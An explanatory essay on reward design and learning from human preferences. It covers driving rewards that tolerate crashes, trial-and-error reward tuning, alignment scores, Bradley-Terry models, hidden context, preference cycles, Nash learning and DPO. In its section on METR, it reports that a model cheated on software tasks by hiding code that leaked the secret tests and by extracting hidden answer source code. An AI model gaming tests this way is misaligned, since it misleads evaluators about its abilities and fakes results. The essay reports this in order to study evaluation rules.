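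Knox and colleagues propose eight checks. Four reveal actual faults: bonuses for progress without a safety guarantee, a ranking that contradicts what nearly everyone would prefer, an unacceptable tolerance for risk, and loopholes that trained agents have found. The other four only raise suspicion. A designer may have left out an outcome or counted it twice, tuned the numbers by trial and error, or published too little for others to check the problem.

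The ranking check compares a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays parked. Nine of the ten rewards allowed the comparison, and seven of them ranked the crash higher. One came from the paper that introduced CARLA, a popular driving simulator. As Knox and colleagues reconstruct it, the car gets 1 point per metre of progress and 0.05 for each km/h of speed it gains. It loses 2 points for leaving its lane completely and 0.00002 for total collision damage. On a route of one kilometre, a car that crashes halfway at 60 km/h has a return of

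500 + 3 − 2 − 0.00002 ≈ 501.

The parked car has a return of 0. The collision penalty would have to exceed 501 before this reward ranked the parked car higher.

Knox and colleagues assumed near-perfect driving up to the crash and did not discount future rewards. One of the seven reward functions was for a racing game, and they accept that real safety standards don't apply to it. The other six were for ordinary driving but came from research projects, so the result is only weak evidence about the cars that companies have put on the road.

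Many of these rewards encourage behaviour that usually goes with good driving, which is a form of reward shaping. Thirteen of the 19 papers used bonuses or penalties of this kind, such as a bonus for keeping to the middle of the lane or overtaking. A penalty for changing lanes also discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian behaving unpredictably. Of the ten papers that Knox and colleagues examined in detail, eight used shaping. None of the eight separated the shaping from the true goal or gave any guarantee that it was safe.

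A reward can also misrank outcomes when it measures something people do want. Suppose a taxi's reward is the share of the route it completes. One taxi always stops halfway, while another completes half its trips and cancels the rest before setting off. Both average 0.5, but Knox and colleagues would much prefer the second for their own commutes.

Most of the eight papers with shaping compared their trained cars by measures other than return, so a reader who learns that a car often crashed can't tell how well it maximised its reward.

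### How much risk a reward accepts

Two of the nine rewards ranked the parked car above the crash and a successful trip above both. These rewards still imply how much crash risk is acceptable. Expected utility theory gives the break-even point, which is the crash probability at which attempting the trip and staying parked have the same expected reward. In one of the two, a car crossing an intersection loses 0.01 for each 0.2-second time step, loses 10 for a collision and gains 1 for reaching the other side. Knox and colleagues assume that a successful crossing takes 4 seconds, a crash happens halfway across, and a car that never moves runs out of time after 20 seconds.

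| Outcome | Time steps | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Successful crossing | 20 | 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 |
| Staying put | 100 | −1 |
| Crash halfway | 10 | −10 − 0.1 = −10.1 |

Let p be the chance of a successful crossing, with a crash otherwise. Driving and staying put are equally good when

0.8p − 10.1(1 − p) = −1,

so 10.9p = 9.1 and p is about 0.835. The reward therefore ranks driving above staying put as long as the risk of a crash is below 16.5 per cent, or about one crossing in six.

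At the crash rate where the car breaks even with a parked one, it completes about 5.06 crossings for each crash (0.835 / 0.165). The crash itself adds half a crossing, for a total of 5.56. Each crossing is about 20 metres long, so this rate is one crash every 0.11 km.

The assumptions change the figure but not the conclusion. When other objects blocked the car's view, the designers gave it 60 seconds instead of 20. Staying put then returns −3, and the acceptable risk rises to 35 per cent. If their discount factor of 0.99 applies at every step of the 20-second version, the acceptable risk is about 13 per cent.

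The other reward, from a system called LeTS-Drive, was the strictest of the nine, with a break-even point of 1.02 km per collision. (The review's appendix lists a crash return of −515.71 for this system, but the reward formula gives about −2,342, which fits the break-even point.) Knox and colleagues estimate that drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17 crash roughly once every 2,000 km, about 2,000 times less often than the break-even rate for this reward. For the intersection reward's break-even point to reach even 2,000 km per collision, its collision penalty would have to rise from 10 to about 180,000.

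Designers have a reason to avoid such penalties. A car that has barely begun to learn will crash often, so with a large penalty it may learn never to move, because staying still maximises its reward while it drives so badly. It might then never improve. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a more competent policy, or with a small penalty that rises to its true value as the car gets better. Both methods address slow learning by changing the training procedure, and they keep the goal strict.

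### Tuning a reward until the agent behaves

Eight of the driving teams told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their rewards. All eight had trained a car, watched it and adjusted the reward until the car drove acceptably. A designer who works this way changes the reward whenever the car misbehaves, even if the learning algorithm caused the problem.

In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues studied how trial and error affects the rewards people design. Of the 24 experts they surveyed, 92 per cent had designed their most recent reward this way. They then gave 30 people an hour each to train an agent on a small task called Hungry-Thirsty. Most of the 30 were doctoral students, and all had done research on reinforcement learning, used it in research or passed an in-depth course.

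The agent moves around a grid with food in one corner and water in another. It can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and it is hungry unless it has just eaten. On each step, it becomes thirsty again with a probability of 0.1. The goal is for the agent to avoid hunger on as many of the 200 steps as possible. Participants chose a learning algorithm, its settings and four rewards, one for each combination of hunger and thirst. A reward of 1 whenever the agent isn't hungry, and 0 otherwise, matches the goal exactly. All the available algorithms could learn from this reward, but 97 per cent of participants added encouragement beyond it.

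Booth and colleagues separated faults in the reward from faults in learning by using value iteration, which calculates a nearly optimal policy instead of learning one by trial and error. A participant's reward passed if the resulting policy kept the agent fed as well as the policy for the exact reward did. When the food and water were in adjacent corners, 83 per cent of the rewards passed. Only 47 per cent passed both in that layout and with the food and water in opposite corners, so the other 53 per cent were wrong for the task, however good the learning algorithm.

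One participant gave −1 for being hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and 1 for being neither. These numbers look sensible as ratings of the four situations. But suppose the food is nine steps from the water and the agent can eat for five steps before it has to go back for a drink. A round trip earns roughly

9 × 0.3 + 5 × 1 + 9 × (−1) = −1.3.

Staying at the water for the same 23 steps earns about 23 × 0.3 = 6.9, so the best policy under this reward is to drink forever and never eat. Booth and colleagues found that 83 per cent of participants rated situations in this way, while only 30 per cent mentioned that rewards add up over time.

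They also looked for overfitting, which means that a reward suits one learning algorithm or setting but works less well with others. They counted participants as having overfitted if, with at least one of three standard algorithms, an earlier reward did much better than the one they submitted. Of the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that was right at least in the easier layouts, 15 (68 per cent) had overfitted. With one participant's early reward, an algorithm called DDQN reached a total of about 138,000 steps without hunger over 5,000 episodes, or 28 per episode. With the reward that participant submitted, it reached a total of about 1,000.

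An overfitted reward can still have the right optimal policy. In a separate experiment, Booth and colleagues tested a reward that was correct in the easier layouts. With this reward, DDQN achieved about 232,000 steps without hunger and another algorithm, A2C, only 107, so the difference came from how well each algorithm could maximise the reward.

They also ranked 5,196 rewards by how well agents trained on them performed. Changing the learning rate, which controls how strongly each new experience affects the agent, produced an almost unrelated ranking (correlation 0.11). Changing the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8 had a similar effect (0.07), but this is weaker evidence of overfitting because the discount factor is part of the objective.

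The 68 per cent figure may overstate the problem. Participants could win $10 if their combination of reward, algorithm and settings produced one of the ten best agents, which encouraged them to fit the reward to the algorithm. The finding that 53 per cent of the rewards were wrong is more worrying, because participants had only four numbers to set and knew that the food and water could move.

### A score for agreement with a person's ranking

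Testing rewards by value iteration requires an exact statement of the goal, which the designers of a self-driving car don't have. They could instead use the test by Muslimani and colleagues, which relies on a person's own rankings. Its score, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, counts how often the reward ranks a pair as the person does:

coefficient = (P − Q) / √[(P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y)]

P is the number of pairs on which the person and the reward agree, and Q is the number on which they disagree. X is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and Y is the number tied only in the person's ranking. The score is 1 for complete agreement and −1 for a complete reversal.

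Suppose the office manager compares five pairs of deliveries. The reward agrees with her on three, disagrees on one and ties on one where she has a preference. The coefficient is

(3 − 1) / √(5 × 4) = 2/4.47 ≈ 0.45.

If the reward had reversed the tied pair, the coefficient would be (3 − 2)/5 = 0.2, so a tie lowers the coefficient less than a reversal does.

Multiplying the reward by a positive constant does not change the score. Potential-based shaping does not change it in endless tasks either, if both options in each pair start from the same distribution of states.

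A reward can score high despite a serious fault, because every pair counts equally. The parent who would rather leave the car parked than accept a 10 per cent chance of a crash disagrees with the example reward of 10, 0 and −50 on only one pair out of six, so that reward still scores (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67.

The score depends heavily on which outcomes the person compares. The intersection reward gets a perfect 1 if the person compares only a success, a parked car and a crash, because it ranks them correctly. Adding a lottery with a 90 per cent chance of success and a 10 per cent chance of a crash shows the reward's tolerance for risk. The lottery has an expected return of 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.1 × 10.1 = −0.29, so the reward ranks it above the parked car, which has a return of −1. A cautious person would rank the parked car higher, which would lower the score to 0.67.

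Muslimani and colleagues tested the score with 11 practitioners, who repeatedly chose the better of two rewards for Hungry-Thirsty. The practitioners could always see 12 trajectories in an expert's order of preference. They chose the reward that led to better agents 65 per cent of the time without the score, 93 per cent with it, and 95 per cent with the score and a chart of the disagreements. Their average workload rating on a seven-point scale was 3.19 without the score, 1.96 with it, and 1.83 with the score and the chart.

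This is good evidence that people find the score easier to use than a bare list of numbers. It is weaker evidence that the score captures what a person wants, because the task's own measure of success determined both the "expert" ranking and which reward was better. The practitioners also only had to choose between finished rewards.

### Writing a reward with help

In a later study, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) asked people to set the numbers themselves for Lunar Lander, a simulation in which an agent must land a vehicle between two flags. Its reward has eight weights, covering different aspects of the flight. This time the preferences came from a person, one of the researchers, who watched 148 pairs of clips and chose the better landing in each.

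Eleven practitioners tuned the weights after watching 15 of the pairs. All of them could see the return that their current weights gave each clip, and six also saw the coefficient. The researchers then trained agents on the finished rewards. Agents landed on the pad in 63 per cent of test runs when the practitioner had seen the coefficient, and in 20 per cent when the practitioner hadn't. Those who saw the coefficient also reported a workload about 30 per cent lower.

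The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.042), but the groups were very small. The standard error for the five people without the score was 20 percentage points, as large as their average, which is what one perfect reward and four complete failures would produce. The training method landed on the pad every time with the simulator's default reward, so the failures came from the participants' rewards, although some of those might have ranked landings correctly but been hard to learn from.

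Seeing the coefficient reduced people's work only slightly, from an average of 50 weight adjustments to 44. Muslimani and colleagues therefore developed Soft-TAC, a smooth version of the coefficient that a computer can maximise directly. For each pair, it passes the difference in return through a curve that levels off near 1 when the reward clearly agrees with the person's judgement and near −1 when it clearly disagrees. Pairs with clear disagreement then have little influence on further training, which helps if the person made a mistake but could also mean ignoring a correct judgement.

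Agents trained with the weights that Soft-TAC learned from the 148 pairs landed on the pad in 70 per cent of runs. Weights learned with cross-entropy, the usual training objective, led to landings in 50 per cent of runs, but the difference was not statistically significant. Soft-TAC had a clearer advantage in the racing simulator Gran Turismo 7, where the preferences came from lap times. It gave progress along the track a weight of 7.0, compared with 0.5 for cross-entropy and 1.0 in the default reward. Lap times averaged 270.7 seconds with Soft-TAC, 277.7 with cross-entropy and 276.0 with the default reward.

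All these methods need recordings of behaviour for people to compare. Some recordings must show bad behaviour, which can be dangerous to collect. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, propose using imaginary trajectories instead. Their method, EARS, starts with a conversation between two language models, one playing the people affected and the other a facilitator. The conversation produces a short list of measurable outcomes and a plausible range for each. For pandemic rules, the list might include the number of critically ill patients and the strictness of the lockdown.

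An imaginary trajectory is a set of totals drawn at random from those ranges. EARS collects preferences between pairs that differ in at most two outcomes, choosing the pairs whose ranking is most uncertain given the answers so far. For example, earlier answers may show that avoiding one critical case is worth between one and five weeks of lockdown. If one plan has two more cases than another but six fewer weeks of lockdown, its net advantage is between 6 − 10 = −4 and 6 − 2 = 4 weeks, so either plan could be preferred and the question is worth asking. If it has 12 fewer weeks of lockdown instead, its advantage is between 2 and 10 weeks, so the earlier answers already imply that it is preferred.

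Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested EARS on pandemic rules, insulin doses for people with diabetes and motorway driving. They scored each reward by its coefficient against a known true reward on 500 trajectories, which they used only for the evaluation. Rewards from EARS agreed with the true reward more closely than rewards that a language model wrote directly. Giving the language model an extremely detailed description of the true reward often helped no more than giving it no description.

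The preferences in these tests came from the true reward or from a language model, so they do not show whether EARS can capture the wishes of a health official or a patient. If the two language models leave an outcome off the list, more comparisons will not add it. The evidence on handwritten rewards also comes from a small group of researchers. W. Bradley Knox and Peter Stone helped write the driving review, and at least one of them is an author of every other study described here, including EARS.

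### Scoring a model that cheats

People who evaluate current frontier models also write rules that score behaviour, and those rules rank outcomes just as a reward does. The research organisation METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic setup.

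METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

| What to do with a cheating run | Time horizon | 95 per cent interval | Where the rule ranks cheating |
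|---|---|---|---|
| Count it as a failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | Level with an honest failure |
| Discard it | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Between an honest failure and an honest success |
| Count it as a success | Over 270 hours | Not given | Level with an honest success |

Discarding the cheating runs favours cheating over an honest failure. Suppose a model has four honest successes, three honest failures and three cheating runs. Without the cheating runs, its success rate is 4/7, or 57 per cent. Cheating in one of the runs it honestly failed would have raised the rate to 4/6, or 67 per cent, while cheating in one it honestly solved would have lowered it to 3/6, or 50 per cent.

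METR's standard rule counts cheating as failure, which removes that advantage. But none of the three rules ranks cheating below an honest failure, as a company might if it would rather have a model admit that it failed than fake a result.

METR does not regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement of what the model can do. Discarding the cheating runs left no data for several of the most informative long tasks, and 270 hours is far beyond the range the tasks can measure reliably. Even the standard rule mixes ability with conduct, because a model that cheats on a task it could have solved honestly gets the same score as one that could not have solved it. METR also believes the prompts and the exact wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so the same model might get a different time horizon if someone rewrote them.

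## Evidence from rewards learned from human comparisons

A company can write a rule to score software tasks, but it would struggle to write one for good advice. Instead, it usually uses reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF): it asks people to pick the better of two replies, fits a reward model to many such choices, and trains the language model to produce replies that score highly. People don't have to work out reward values themselves, which they got wrong in Hungry-Thirsty. But the reward model still gives each reply a single number, and people's choices may not be consistent with any such scores.

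### From choices to scores

Most reward models use a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If replies A and B have the scores r(A) and r(B), the probability that a person picks A is

P(A over B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)).

The probability depends only on the difference between the scores. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, it is 7.39/(7.39 + 2.72), or about 0.73. Equal scores give 0.5, and a difference of 3 gives 0.95.

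Fitting a reward model means using the formula in reverse, to infer scores from recorded choices. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains that the usual method is maximum likelihood, which finds the scores that make those choices most probable. If 60 people out of 100 pick A, the best-fitting probability is 0.6, and the score difference is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. In practice the scores come from a neural network, so the company can also score replies that nobody has compared. The same formula works for robots, with the return of each recorded trajectory as its score.

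### What a ranking leaves open

Suppose a user ranks three replies a, b and c from best to worst. The utilities 1, 0.9 and 0 fit this ranking, and so do 1, 0.1 and 0. An even gamble between a and c has an expected utility of 0.5, so b is better than the gamble under the first set of utilities and worse under the second. This matters in training because a language model's policy is itself a gamble over replies. Von Neumann and Morgenstern found the relative sizes of the gaps between utilities by asking about gambles, but annotators normally compare one definite reply with another.

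The Bradley-Terry formula calculates the size of score differences from choice frequencies. If the user picks a over b 55 per cent of the time and b over c 90 per cent of the time, the score differences are 0.20 and 2.20. On a scale from 0 for c to 1 for a, b then scores 2.20/2.40, or about 0.92.

This only works if people choose less consistently when less is at stake, and often they don't. Almost everyone notices a spelling mistake, so the reply without it may win 95 per cent of the time and score 2.9 points higher. But if few annotators notice a wrong dose in a list of medicines, the correct list may win only 55 per cent of the time and score 0.2 points higher.

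A perfectly consistent user causes a different problem. If she always picks a over b, b over c, and a over c, the likelihood of her choices keeps rising as the scores move apart, so no finite scores fit best. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) handle such cases in *Distributional Preference Learning* by adding a small penalty for large scores. By symmetry, b's score is then exactly halfway between those of a and c, whether b's true utility is 0.9 or 0.1.

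A comparison also doesn't reveal the reason for a choice. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a person teaching a robot to fetch a toy box, who always prefers a large red box to a small blue one. A reward for redness fits these answers as well as a reward for size, but fails when the large box is blue. Hwang and colleagues therefore ask for a short reason with each choice. They report reward accuracy up to 1.5 times that of other methods when conditions change. A reason such as "because it is bigger" helps show what matters to the person, but not how much delay they would accept for a given increase in size.

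### When people disagree

Companies usually pool the choices of many annotators. Suppose 60 per cent of users gain 1 from getting reply A instead of B, and the other 40 per cent lose 10. If everyone picks the reply that is better for them, the reward model scores A higher by 0.41. The average user, however, loses

0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 10 = −3.4.

The score difference would still be 0.41 if the minority lost 1,000 each.

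Siththaranjan and colleagues use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects people's answers but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who the annotator is, which instructions they followed, or what day it was. In their example, an assistant for college applicants learns from customers who mostly come from wealthy families. Most of these customers would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, so training makes the assistant mention it less. This saves the majority a little time but may deprive poorer students of the chance to afford college.

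A Bradley-Terry model provably orders options by their Borda count, a voting rule that scores an option by its chance of being chosen in a pairwise comparison, averaged across every option in the set. The proof assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of all pairs, and a model flexible enough to give each option any score.

Suppose 60 per cent of annotators rank three replies A, B, C and 40 per cent rank them B, A, C. Counting a reply against itself as 0.5, the Borda counts are

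A: (0.5 + 0.6 + 1)/3 = 0.70 and B: (0.4 + 0.5 + 1)/3 ≈ 0.63.

If the minority pretends that A is the worst reply, A's chance of beating C drops to 0.6 and its count to 0.57, while B's count stays at 0.63. B then has the highest score, although 60 per cent of annotators still pick A over B. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that annotators therefore have an incentive to misreport their preferences. The same reversal would occur if the minority honestly ranked A last, so the order of A and B depends partly on whether C is included.

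The learned scores rank replies in the same order as their average utilities if disagreement among users only adds independent random noise, with the same well-behaved distribution, to each reply's utility. But no method can recover that order from comparisons in every case, even with unlimited data. For example, a minority that loses 10 units of utility from a reply makes the same choices as one that loses 0.1, but the average user loses 3.4 in the first case and gains 0.56 in the second.

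Groups with different preferences can also produce the same pairwise results. Suppose half of one town ranks the replies A, B, C and the other half C, B, A. In another town, half rank them A, C, B and half B, C, A. Every pair splits evenly in both towns, but nobody ranks B last in the first town and nobody ranks C last in the second. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) states that identifying such groups requires rankings of three or more replies.

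### An experiment with two kinds of labels

Siththaranjan and colleagues studied the effects of hidden context using a public dataset from Anthropic. In half of its comparisons, people chose the more helpful reply, and in the other half they chose the less harmful one. A reward model trained on all of them gets no information about which criterion applied. The researchers then gave it pairs of replies to jailbreaks (prompts designed to trick a model into giving harmful answers) and counted how often it scored the harmful reply above the safe one.

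They also trained models that give each reply a probability distribution over possible scores. A wide distribution is a sign that hidden context matters for that reply. A cautious developer can judge replies by a low point in the distribution, such as the 1st percentile.

| Reward model | Labels used in training | Scores the harmful reply higher | Agrees with people on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
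| Single score | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Single score | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Single score | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Distribution over fixed scores | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| The same, judged by its lowest 1 per cent | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The distribution alone did slightly worse than a single score. The improvement came from judging replies cautiously, by their lowest scores, which penalises those that do well by one criterion and badly by the other. This gives the most weight to the criterion or group for which a reply scores lowest, a choice the annotators never made. The method is most useful when nobody recorded the context of the labels, since a developer who had kept the two sets apart could have weighed them openly.

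### Majorities that form a cycle

Pooling can also produce preferences that no score can match, as in Condorcet's paradox. Suppose three equal groups of people rank three replies in the orders A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. Two thirds of people prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. Each reply has a Borda count of 0.5, so a Bradley-Terry model gives all three the same score and predicts an even split for every pair. Under this reward, always giving reply A is as good as any other policy, even though two thirds of people prefer C.

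Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, prove that, without ties, a score can agree with every majority choice if and only if those choices contain no cycle, such as majorities preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. Three replies can be ranked in six ways. When the researchers randomly drew the share of people holding each ranking, about 6 per cent of the draws produced a cycle.

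They also prove that the probability of a cycle approaches 1 as the number of replies grows. This is a limited problem for reward models because the result depends on a fixed number of annotators who draw their rankings at random. In their more general version, each reply has a weight, and the probability that an annotator ranks one reply above another is its weight divided by the sum of the two weights. This is another form of the Bradley-Terry formula. With a fixed set of replies of different weights and enough annotators, the majorities would follow the weights and there would be no cycles. The theorem therefore applies more to small panels than to large populations. A single cycle among thousands of replies also does little harm if all the replies in it are bad.

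### How often judges contradict themselves

The psychologist Amos Tversky reported intransitive choices by individuals in 1969, but recent measurements mostly concern language models, which now do much of the judging. In its summary of the results, *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) reports that intransitive judgements are common, that their frequency varies between models and tasks, and that weaker judges produce more of them.

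*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) suggests that an apparent cycle in a judge's preferences may come from several consistent rankings rather than random answers. A model may follow one ranking in some conversations and a different one in others, and pooling the answers can then produce a cycle. Combining conflicting criteria can also produce one. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) treated measures such as accuracy and running time as voters ranking language models, and found a cycle in 51 of 57 exam subjects. Because those voters were measurements, the figure doesn't show how often people's majorities form cycles.

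Showing that preferences fit a ranking takes a lot of data. Toyoda (2026), in *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity*, points out that finding no cycles is not evidence that there are none, and proposes a test that assumes a condition fails unless the data show that it holds. The condition is weak: if A beats B at least half the time and B beats C at least half the time, A must beat C at least half the time. If the better of two options wins 60 per cent of the recorded choices in each of three pairs, confirming the condition at the usual 5 per cent level takes about 105 comparisons of every pair, by Toyoda's formula. If it wins 55 per cent, the number rises to about 420. A dataset that spreads its comparisons over a million different pairs can't pass such a test.

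*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) defends the Bradley-Terry model on practical grounds, as a smooth approximation of preferences that are noisy and partly intransitive, and concentrates further labelling on the pairs that fit it badly. In its analysis of human agreement, labels made by people and language models together reached 93 per cent on objective questions and 84 per cent on subjective ones, compared with 81 and 76 per cent for people alone. Errors of this size may well do more damage than intransitive preferences. However, the method corrects or gives less weight to labels that contradict a trusted reward model, which is appropriate when those labels are mistakes but not when they reflect the sincere preferences of a minority.

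### Asking how much better

Annotators can also say how strongly they prefer a reply. Some recent datasets use seven levels, from "significantly worse" to "significantly better". In earlier methods, engineers chose a weight or margin for each level by hand. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) instead learns thresholds that divide the score difference into intervals, one per level, with some random variation around them.

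This can correct the example of the harmed minority. Suppose the 60 per cent call A "slightly better" and the 40 per cent call B "significantly better". With thresholds at 0.5, 1.5 and 3 in each direction, the best-fitting scores put B ahead by about 0.5, but with thresholds at 1, 3 and 5, A stays ahead by a little under 0.1. The labels help, but the result depends on thresholds that come from the whole dataset. "Significantly better" is also the top of the scale, so a user who loses 10 and one who loses 1,000 both choose it. Two people may also mean different things by that label.

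The method's results are good but uneven. The version with symmetric thresholds scored highest overall in seven of 12 comparisons across two benchmarks, two datasets and three base models, while simpler methods scored highest in four. On 448 test examples, it predicted the exact level 29.7 per cent of the time and came within one level 72.5 per cent of the time. On one benchmark, it made 282 errors, compared with 433 for an ordinary Bradley-Terry model.

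In one robustness test, Afsharrad and colleagues shifted every strength label in the training data by one level, and the average benchmark score barely changed. They see this as an advantage, because the thresholds absorb consistent errors. The result also suggests that these benchmarks give little information about whether the strengths are right, since they mostly test which of two replies scores higher.

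### Keeping more than one number

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) trains a reward model that assigns a probability to every rating on a fixed scale. If half the annotators love a reply and half hate it, the model can assign high probability to both high and low ratings. Its best version averaged 74.2 on four benchmarks, against 68.6 for a Bradley-Terry model of similar size, though the two were built on different language models. To compare replies or train on them, the method still reduces the distribution to one score, which doesn't show the disagreement.

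A vector reward with one entry for each group preserves the disagreement until someone combines the entries. In the earlier example, reply A could have the value (1, −10) relative to B. Someone would then have to decide openly how much weight to give each group. But comparisons only reveal the signs of these entries, so their sizes have to come from another source.

Drago and colleagues' model learns a vector partly from "incomparable" answers. They note that people give this answer either because the options really conflict, or because the question is unclear or they aren't answering rationally. The model assumes a conflict, so an annotator who presses "incomparable" because she is tired would appear to have competing objectives.

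Another option is to model the cycles themselves. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) splits preferences into a transitive part and a cyclic part. Its tests use four replies, where one beats the other three and those three form a cycle. A single score can get at most five of the six pairs right, but the combined model learned all six. The researchers had built each cycle by switching criteria, so that one reply might win on honesty and the next on helpfulness. If they had given the reward model the criterion for each pair, no cycle would have remained.

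### Training as a game

Rémi Munos and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced Nash learning from human feedback, which does not use a score. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) describes its two stages. Developers first fit a preference model, which takes two replies and predicts how likely people are to choose one over the other. They then look for a Nash equilibrium, which is a policy whose replies no other policy can beat more than half the time. The Markov decision contest of Colaço Carr and colleagues uses the same idea.

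With the three equal groups, the equilibrium gives each reply a third of the time. If the majorities are unequal, so are the shares. Suppose A beats B with 60 per cent, B beats C with 70 per cent, and C beats A with 80 per cent. The equilibrium gives A a third of the time, B half the time and C a sixth of the time. Against a rival that always answers A, it wins with probability

1/3 × 0.5 + 1/2 × 0.4 + 1/6 × 0.8 = 0.5,

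and the result is the same against B and C.

This is an advantage over a single score, which can't represent the cycle. Liu and colleagues also argue that mixing preserves minority preferences. They prove that, without ties, the equilibrium mixes replies exactly when no reply beats every other by a majority. When one does, the equilibrium always gives that reply. In the example with the harmed minority, A beats B with 60 per cent, so Nash learning gives everyone A, and the average user still loses 3.4. The method handles cycles but, like the Bradley-Terry model, doesn't account for strength of preference.

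Mixing replies is also a crude way to serve people with different preferences. With three equal groups and three replies given equally often, each user gets their favourite reply a third of the time and their least favourite just as often. An assistant that knew each user's group could always give them their favourite.

### Training without a reward model

Direct preference optimization, or DPO, which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, also does without a separate reward model, but it keeps the assumption behind one. Its starting point is the usual objective in RLHF, which is the average score minus a penalty for moving away from the original language model. If τ (tau) is the weight of the penalty, the best policy gives a reply y the probability

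π(y) = π₀(y) × e^(r(y)/τ) / Z,

where π₀(y) is the reply's original probability and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the score gives

r(y) = τ ln(π(y)/π₀(y)) + a constant.

DPO puts this expression into the Bradley-Terry formula. The constant cancels because only differences between scores matter, so developers can fit the language model directly to people's choices, which removes a stage of training. But Afsharrad and colleagues note that DPO still relies on the Bradley-Terry model, implicitly rather than explicitly as in RLHF. Cycles, hidden context and missing strengths therefore cause the same problems in DPO as in RLHF.

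The formula also shows how a narrow majority's preference can dominate a model's answers. Suppose the original model gives A and B equally often, 60 per cent of people prefer A, and τ is 0.1. The score difference is ln 1.5, so training multiplies the odds of A by 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, and the trained model gives A 98 per cent of the time. With τ = 1, it would give A 60 per cent of the time, matching the split among users. The technical setting τ therefore determines how often the model gives the minority's preferred answer, much as the discount factor determined the choice between the corridor and the ramp.

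### The case against preferences as a foundation

All these methods try to capture preferences more accurately. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that accuracy is not the main problem. They call the dominant approach "preferentist" because it treats preferences as basic. Under this approach, an AI system serves one person by satisfying that person's preferences as far as possible, and many people by satisfying some aggregate of their preferences.

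They object that preferences come from values and reasons, which a record of choices leaves out. Values may also be hard to compare, as justice and mercy were for the head teacher. And a theory of rational choice has no standard for which preferences deserve to be satisfied, so a spiteful wish counts as much as a kind one. They propose aligning an AI system with standards that suit its social role and that the people affected have negotiated. For example, a student may prefer an AI tutor that hands over the answers, but a good tutor gives hints. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) takes up this critique and adds that current training methods treat people's preferences as uniform and unchanging, even when the designers want to respect a variety of views.

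*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* calls the Bradley-Terry model "a useful approximation of human preferences" that often works well. This is a good reason to keep using it to choose the clearer of two explanations. It doesn't answer the objection about spiteful wishes, because a reward model that predicts such wishes accurately is working as intended.

A better reply is that comparisons needn't record what annotators want for themselves. A company can ask them which answer a good tutor would give, just as the harmlessness labels in Anthropic's dataset record which answer they judged less harmful. The choices are then evidence about a standard, and most of the technical methods can stay the same. The standard still has to become a training signal, and if that signal is a number, it ranks lotteries like any other numerical objective. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues are most convincing when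 they ask what gives such a ranking its authority. Negotiation is a plausible answer, but the people negotiating still have to combine their views. Students, parents and teachers could collectively rank three tutoring standards in a cycle too, and they would still need a way to settle on one.
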